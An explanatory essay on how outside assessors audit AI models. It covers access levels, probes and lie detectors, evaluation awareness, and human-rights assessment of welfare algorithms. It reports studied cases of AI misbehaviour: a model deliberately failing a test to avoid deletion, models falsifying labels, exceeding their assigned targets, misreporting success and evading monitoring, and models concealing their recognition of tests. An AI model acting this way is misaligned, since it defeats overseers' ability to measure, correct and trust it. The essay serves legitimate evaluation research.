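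Outside evaluators were not yet getting all the access the scheme describes. Those who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, and that no company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They thought companies could clearly provide AL2 access.

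The scheme is useful for describing an evaluation, but it is based on published literature, expert discussions and a reading of the code, so it doesn't show how much more an assessor learns at AL3 than at AL1. Measuring that requires giving different assessors different levels of access to a model whose faults are already known.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed was the only one limited to sending queries, according to Goyal and colleagues.

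This experiment is the best-known experimental evidence for deeper access, but it involved only one model and four teams. The team limited to queries had neither the weights nor the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them it needed, and the data alone may have been enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a review of training data flagged a hidden behaviour that querying the model missed. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats training-data analysis, querying and the study of internals as complementary, and describes combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

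Sheshadri and colleagues tested on a larger scale how much access to the weights helps an auditor. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for one country's interests, and trained away most of the versions' readiness to confess. An AI agent acting as the auditor investigated each version many times with different tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

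With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write varied opening passages for the tested model to continue as plain text. No tool that used the model's internals did as well. One that pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

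Internals may still be informative. In one case a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming problems, a direct clue to the hidden behaviour (cheating on programming tests), but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a better investigator might have followed the clue. The black-box tools also succeeded mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

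### Measuring access against data and computing power

Auditors also differ in how many queries they can make and how much computing power they have. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that varied both along with the level of access. A small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor, and its size represented the auditor's computing power. They trained the probe on cases where they knew the right answer, gave it only the information available at a given level of access, and scored it on cases it hadn't seen. At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence in that output, then its hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

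**Fairness gaps.** For each of 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes), the probe had to estimate the difference between the average predictions for two groups. When the probe was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

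Access mattered little, which makes sense because a gap between average outputs can be measured from the outputs alone. Queries were also scarce throughout. By the formula above, simple counting with 50 queries per group leaves a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points. Compute mattered partly because of the method, since an auditor who just counts acceptances needs hardly any. The probe's input grew with the number of queries, and the smallest probes were sometimes only one or two units wide.

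**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe was given the query and the reported response and used to classify whether they matched. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

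With the model's predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had, because a bare "yes" is the same whichever input produced it. On average, seeing the model's confidence added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

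How much access the auditor needed also depended on how well the developer disguised the substitution. The simulated developer chose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. When Goyal and colleagues dropped this matching, the auditor could detect substitutions almost perfectly from the confidence score alone. They did not test a developer who fabricates the hidden layers too, though that should be harder to do consistently. An assessor of a real product might also catch substitutions without any internal access, by sending the same query from an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers.

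In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked the model whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". An instruction withheld from the probe had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input was the question, the reply and whatever else its level of access allowed.

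Averaged over the four models, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.86 with the text alone and 0.90 when the probabilities of the words in the reply, a form of grey-box information, were included. With one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98, and 100 transcripts gave 0.92. Hidden layers after the first added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The comparison between many transcripts and one hidden layer looks rather different model by model. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

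| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Most of the hidden layer's average advantage over extra transcripts comes from Qwen. The two were practically equal on Gemma, and extra transcripts did better on Mistral. On all four models, having both was better than having either alone.

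The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose a wrong answer to avoid helping, or gave a false description of themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For deliberately wrong answers, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing and somewhat worse than without the hidden layers (0.57 and 0.56). When the detectors had access to hidden layers, adding transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new lies. The detectors probably did worse on new lies because they had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which most of the new cases lacked.

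A detector with a high AUROC can still be of limited use when lies are rare. One that scores 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies that include 100 lies, it would flag 90 lies and nearly 5,000 honest replies. An assessor could use it to choose which transcripts to read, but not to conclude that any particular reply was a lie.

### How far these experiments generalise

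The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks each take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters, while a frontier model has billions. The fairness result probably applies to frontier models too, because the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on model size. It is harder to say which layers of a large model would reveal a substituted answer, or how much they would reveal.

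Goyal and colleagues' plots of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test cases. A real auditor gets one attempt and doesn't know the answers, so she should expect to do worse. The difference can be modest. For Mistral with only the reply text, 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, the best run scored 0.806 and the average was 0.777. The lie-detection scores above are averages, so they don't have this problem.

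A more serious limitation is that the probes learned from replies correctly labelled as lies or honest answers, and an assessor who suspects an unfamiliar kind of deception usually has no such examples. However, a better method might score higher with the same resources, so these scores are not an upper limit on what an auditor could achieve.

The experiments also cover only one part of white-box access, reading activations. They did not include using gradients to search for failures or training the models further, which is where Casper and colleagues' case was strongest. One hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit for detecting a familiar kind of lie, but that gives no reason to think one layer would be enough to uncover a dormant ability to help with cyberattacks.

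### Whether more access is always better

More access is better for an assessor who has the time and skill to use it and who tests her tools on cases unlike those she developed them on. She can ignore extra information, but she has to decide what to ignore, and both AuditBench's agent and the lie detectors sometimes did worse when they had more information.

How much deeper access helps depends on the question. Several thousand more queries help more than the model's weights when measuring a gap in acceptance rates, but no number of predictions alone is enough to detect a developer that swaps answers. Charnock and colleagues wrote that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that they sometimes are. Both can be right, because more queries can make up for missing access only when the outputs contain the needed information and the only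 problem is noise.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A regulator with the weights but only a few days to study them might learn less than one with unlimited queries and several months. Setting a requirement from results on a single model would also be risky, because the benefit of access can vary between models. In the lie-detection task with a small probe, full access added 0.21 to the score on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma.

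More access is therefore not always better, but the experiments give little support to developers who want to offer only black-box access. Querying worked well when the assessor already knew what to count. It was least reliable for detecting hidden objectives and new kinds of deception, where white-box tools were often unreliable too. If either kind of test finds no hidden objective, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

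### What only outside-the-box access can show

Outputs and weights are both evidence of what a model can do. Neither contains a record of what happened on a particular day, or of what the developer knew. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate this with an imaginary financial adviser. A firm builds an assistant on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be:

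- tampered training data
- a corrupted document in the firm's database
- malicious instructions hidden in something the assistant read
- an update to the model
- a weak check on transactions.

The firm can compare its logs with the documents and instructions the assistant used, and replay parts of the incident. The model's developer can check the training data. An outside regulator that sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause from experiments on a substitute model, with much less confidence. Access to the weights would help the regulator investigate only some of the five possible causes. If the cause was a corrupted document, the model may have worked as designed, and the evidence is in the firm's records.

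With access to records, an assessor can also check whether her test inputs resemble real use, which she can't tell from the model's outputs or weights. If she could draw her 3,000 trials at random from actual queries, with safeguards for users' privacy, the rule of three would apply to the system's real use over the period those queries cover. She could also see whether the developer's own tests left out some group of users.

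Knowing how the developer built the model helps an assessor decide where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues point out that human feedback from an unrepresentative group of people suggests particular biases to test for. Audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that earlier users of the data had overlooked. A tester might eventually notice the effects of such material in a model's outputs, but would have trouble tracing them to the training data.

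Outside-the-box evidence is also the only good way to find out whether a developer acted responsibly, and a company's summary of it is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR would have needed to see those results to check the claim.

This kind of access depends on what the company has kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some of the evidence closest to an incident, such as the exact text the model was processing and its activations at that moment, exists only briefly, and that companies rarely save it. Databases change, and a developer can update a model without telling anyone. Outsiders have no standard way to confirm which version produced a recorded answer, so even an investigator with full access to the current model may not be studying the version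 that caused the harm.

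## When systems or developers behave differently under examination

Assessors usually test an AI system to learn how it will behave in use, so they have to assume that it behaves the same way under test. Test results alone can't confirm that assumption. Suppose model A never gives dangerous advice, while model B withholds it only when it recognises a test. If B recognises every test, the two models will produce identical results, however many tests the assessor runs.

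A test result with no failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the trials as tests. If a model passes 3,000 trials but recognised 90% of them, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, while 3,000 would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. The assessor usually doesn't know which trials the model recognised, or even how many.

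Volkswagen exploited the same assumption by selling diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an assessor can face the same problem even when the developer is honest.

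### Three ways the inference can fail

A model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters to an assessor if it changes how the model behaves.

A developer can present a more favourable system or record by choosing which version outsiders see, which internal results to pass on and how to answer questions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the material it received included OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Nothing suggests that those answers were misleading, but METR couldn't have learned from the model's behaviour whether they were complete. A falsified transcript or the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment would be more extreme cases.

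The tested version may also differ from the deployed one, often without any intent to mislead. When people tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps, the software sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, one of those apps recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. A mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI ran many of the tests in its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), without the safeguards used in the public product.

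Technical proof that the tested and deployed versions match would address only this last problem. Volkswagen would have passed such a check because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

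Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, when ideally it would have explained none.

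Chinese models can also recognize when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. Scores from different test designs are not comparable, so this result doesn't show whether Kimi recognizes tests more or less often than the American models do.

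Models can recognise many more tests than they mention. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed awareness more often (11%).

Other models' reasoning often refers to being evaluated. Apollo Research read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces in six test environments and found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of these environments, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI reports that Apollo, which had three days for the work, did not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment (roughly,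 whether it pursues what its developers intend).

Such remarks are much rarer in real use. In March 2026 OpenAI reported searching for "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task. It confirmed cases in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The models and methods differ from Apollo's, but a more than thousandfold gap suggests that what a model writes in a safety test is not typical of what it writes in real use.

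With white-box access, researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test even when this never appears in the trace. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models contain information about the difference, but not that they act on it.

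Anthropic tried to measure that connection for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored them. The judge's scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether the tests made the model look better than it is.

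### Whether recognition changes conduct

The best evidence comes from changing what a model is led to think about its situation and measuring what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports results from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers removed or inserted remarks about evaluation in o3's reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, saying that the test measured behaviour.

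| Model | Change | Conduct measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Remarks about evaluation removed | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Remarks about evaluation inserted | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Line about testing added | Shortcuts | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Line about testing added | Shortcuts | 34% | 7% |

o3 behaved better when it recognized a test, and Fable 5.2 behaved better when the prompt included a line about testing. Neither experiment shows how often the models misbehave in real use. The Fable result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line, in which case the 34% figure understates how often it would misbehave if it suspected nothing.

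Awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

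Bad results are therefore ambiguous too. In simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, including open-source software projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, these attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute added that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection against real harm.

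In tests of ability, success still shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may have failed on purpose. O'Brien describes an experiment in which o3, after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the right answers to a chemistry test but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although the model appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The effect of such awareness varies so much in size and direction that assessors can't apply a standard correction.

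### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need white-box access to keep testing for deception and loss of control. Its argument starts from the concern that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated its awareness in its reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

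To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, Apollo's team edited o3's reasoning, which it could do only because it had more than ordinary access. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that are associated with being evaluated, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume models are always aware of being evaluated and that this awareness materially affects black-box results. It asks for raw reasoning traces, activations, permission to train the model further and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent of any method a developer has for making a model treat a test as real.

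Internal measurements may also fail to carry over to new cases, as often happened when Goyal and colleagues tried their probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Weakening an internal signal may change more than the model's internal representation of whether it is being tested, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. Validating either method would require knowing how the model behaves in real use, which is what the assessor was trying to find out.

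Apollo's assumption about black-box results also looks too broad to be accurate, though it may be a sensible precaution. Mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference in Hsu and Arnesen's study, and peralice found a large effect by editing only a prompt, which any customer could do. White-box access still seems worth having, because it lets an assessor check one imperfect method against another that fails for different reasons. But a probe that finds no awareness doesn't prove that the model mistook the test for real use.

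### Remedies and the doubt each leaves

Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low deception rates partly because it recognised that it was being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic called the model's behaviour an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

Realism is hard to measure, though. OpenAI simulated Codex tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge which record was real in pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6% because a mix of models had produced the original traffic. But the judge was an older model and may miss differences that Astra can detect.

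If an assessor doesn't announce a test, the developer can't prepare a better version for it. The model may still recognise the test.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes that developers have a new model continue real past conversations. In the Astra simulation, which used 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, the drop was about 57%. This is some evidence that stated awareness of being evaluated didn't produce the improvement, but unstated awareness still could have. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask a new model to do.

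OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data, because users' conversations are private. Outsiders can sometimes collect their own. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. These rates come directly from real use, but it is less certain that they apply to other users, and the study could count only misbehaviour that left a trace in the record.

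Much of the evidence that models are aware of being tested comes from their reasoning traces, but a model may stop writing about that awareness. In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention the oversight. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If a trace doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise it, although a mention is good evidence that it did.

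**Comparison across versions.** Running the same test on successive models removes some errors, but not those caused by a change in how often the models recognise tests. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 20% of situations they take to be real and never in tests they recognise. If the older one recognises 30% of tests and the newer one 80%, the measured rate falls from 14% to 4%, even though both still behave the same way in situations they take to be real. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of temptations to cheat, peralice measured an average cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but concluded that the two models seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often.

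O'Brien recommends stronger monitoring after release because pre-release testing has become less reliable. Monitoring can also show whether test results predict behaviour after release. OpenAI built tests from real incidents and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. This supports inferring behaviour in use from test results, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed. Monitoring can't prevent the first harm, and monitors that rely on reasoning traces will miss what a model leaves out of them.

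### How to word a conclusion

Some evaluators have declined to draw a conclusion. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three kinds of extreme scenario because the model often said it was being tested and the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused, for similar reasons, to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. METR did report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that its measurement of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

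A limited finding is usually more useful than none. It should identify the version tested and the safeguards in place, the number of trials, how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether anyone measured the effect. For example:

> In 3,000 trials of the release version with its filters off, we saw no falsified records. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of trials. We did not measure whether this affected its behavior, so we do not estimate how often it would falsify records in actual use.

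The claim "The model does not falsify records" would go well beyond this evidence. The statement "We found no evidence that the model falsifies records" would be true, but many readers would take it to mean the same thing.

The assessor should also say what would change her conclusion, and revise it when that happens. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

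## Why assessing human-rights impacts takes more than testing a model

Even if a model never detected that it was being tested and its developer hid nothing, the test results would describe only the model. A human-rights assessment covers what happens to people when an organisation uses it. For example, a city might want to use a model to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate for fraud. An assessor who knows the model's exact error rates still doesn't know whether the city will suspend payments during an investigation, whether it can legally use the data, or how a family that loses two months' income by mistake can get it back.

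### What a rights assessment asks

The assessor first lists the people the system could affect and the rights at stake for each. The city's model could affect applicants' rights to social security, privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. It could also affect people who never apply, such as a partner whose records the city adds to an applicant's file, or someone in need who stays away for fear of an investigation.

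The assessor then judges how severe each possible harm is, usually by three criteria from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and remediability (how fully it can be put right). *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same criteria for AI. A harm can rate high on one criterion and low on another. If the city pays 5,000 people a week late, the scope is large but the harm is modest and mostly reparable. If one family is evicted because its payments stopped, the scope is tiny, but repaying the money won't restore the home. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe.

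The severity of an interference with a right does not by itself determine whether it is lawful. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions, but many others can be restricted under certain conditions. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a public authority may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

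The assessor needs separate evidence for each condition. To judge lawfulness, she has to compare the statute with what the system does with people's data. To judge necessity, she needs to know how well less intrusive methods work, such as random checks or a clearer application form. Proportionality depends on what the city gains from the system, how the system affects people, and what protects them when it is wrong.

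### How an accurate model can violate rights

Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 are fraudulent. The model flags 450 of the fraudulent ones and 475 of the 9,500 honest ones. It is right about 94.75% of the applications, yet more than half of the people it flags are honest. The harm to them depends on what the city does after a flag, which has no effect on the model's test results. Little harm follows if an official phones to check a payslip, but if the city freezes payments until it has finished investigating, 475 honest households lose their income.

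Even a perfectly accurate model could violate human rights. Suppose the model flagged all 500 fraudulent applications and no others, but needed every applicant's bank statements and medical records to do it. The city would have intruded on the privacy of 9,500 honest people, and a court would ask what law allowed this and whether a simpler check would have caught most of the fraud. Accuracy can also make a violation worse. For example, a face-recognition system that never makes a mistake is a better tool for tracking people who attend protests.

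Equal error rates across groups don't rule out discrimination, because the city also chooses where to use the model. If the city scores applicants only in poor districts, people there will face more investigations than equally honest people elsewhere. Assessors could detect this from a list of the districts, but not by testing the model.

### A HUDERIA assessment, step by step

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements (context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan), followed by repeated review. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems, and they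 may change the order or use only parts of it. An outsider can still use it as a list of what to ask for. Applying it to the city's model would require roughly the following evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who mostly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's purpose, its data, the role of staff, the people it may affect | The city; the developer for the model's design |
| Risk factors | Applicable law, known limits of the model, past discrimination, staff training | The city, the developer, community groups |
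| Mapping of impacts | Which rights are at stake for which groups, with first estimates of severity and probability | The city's case files; claimants |
| Triage | How well existing checks work, and whether the city has the data and staff to use the model safely | The city |
| Engagement | What an investigation does to a household, and which mistakes people can't get corrected | Claimants and their advisers |
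| Detailed assessment | How each harm would come about, error rates by group, who is most exposed | The city, the developer, claimants |
| Mitigation and remedies | How long appeals take, how often they succeed, who restores lost payments | The city, courts, legal-aid lawyers |
| Review | Logs, complaints, changes to the model, the law or the population | The city, the developer, claimants |

The first four rows make up the context-based risk analysis. Risk factors are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it, such as a history of biased enforcement. In the mapping step, the team estimates the scale, scope, reversibility (HUDERIA's term for remediability) and probability of harm for each combination of a right and an affected group.

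The assessment can end at triage if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or if the team decides that it is incompatible with human rights and drops it. HUDERIA offers "zero questions" to help with this decision. One is whether existing technologies and procedures would solve the problem better. Others concern the quality of the data, how fairly the effects would fall on different groups, and the chance that someone will use the system for another purpose. For the city, the most useful evidence would be the record of its present fraud checks, which the developer has probably never seen.

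The zero questions also include whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This is reasonable to ask before spending money, but it differs from the legal test. A system can bring large overall benefits and still be unlawful, for example because no statute permits the use of the data.

Stakeholder engagement starts with identifying who has the most at risk and the least influence over the design. The team then considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, sets objectives, picks a method such as interviews or workshops, and carries it out. Claimants may know that honest people often miss the deadline for sending documents because the office's letters are hard to understand. If the training data record a missed deadline as a sign of fraud, the model will learn the mistake, and a test against the same data will score it as correct. But under HUDERIA, the organisation decides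 whether to engage stakeholders at all.

In the detailed assessment, the team works out how each harm would happen and revises its estimates. Scope here includes how long the effects last and what share of each group they reach. In HUDERIA's example, a model allocates public benefits, and poorer people may be heavily exposed to it even if they are a small part of the population. The team also considers cumulative effects, such as those from several agencies using similar systems on the same families.

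The mitigation plan gives first priority to avoiding a harm, then to reducing it, then to restoring people to their earlier position, and last to compensating them. The city might avoid the worst harm by continuing payments during investigations, without changing the model. Reviews continue until the city retires the system, because a new benefit rule or a change in who applies can make an old assessment wrong.

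The developer's test results are mainly useful for the risk factors and the detailed assessment, so even an outsider with full access to the developer's model and records could not complete most rows of the table.

### Three Dutch welfare systems

Dutch authorities have used several systems like the city's model. Outsiders examined three of them with very different access.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several government bodies to produce reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing and education. Civil-society groups and a trade union federation took the Dutch state to court. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

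The court had the legislation and a general description of the process. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used self-learning techniques, and the court wrote that it couldn't check the government's account. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque, with too few safeguards, to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The legislation didn't require the authorities to notify each person on whom they filed a risk report.

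The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a danger of discrimination but couldn't tell whether any had occurred. The judgment didn't reveal which indicators led to a report or how often the reports were wrong. The court could still reach a well-founded conclusion about legality with almost no access, whereas a safety tester without evidence usually can't conclude anything. This was possible because the government had to justify the interference, and its secrecy counted against it.

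From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud and help decide whom to investigate. It suspended the model in 2021, the year the city's court of audit warned of possible bias. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its training data and technical documents, partly through freedom-of-information requests. They published their findings in March 2023.

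Because the journalists had the model, they could run it on invented people and change one characteristic at a time. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 inputs, 54 of which came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. For some of these, the software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

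A claimant who received a letter from the city could not have discovered any of this. A reporter with only the list of inputs would have known that language mattered, but not in which direction. Only the technical material showed how comments were treated. But the journalists couldn't learn from the model how investigators questioned people or searched through their finances, so they had to talk to people who had been through it.

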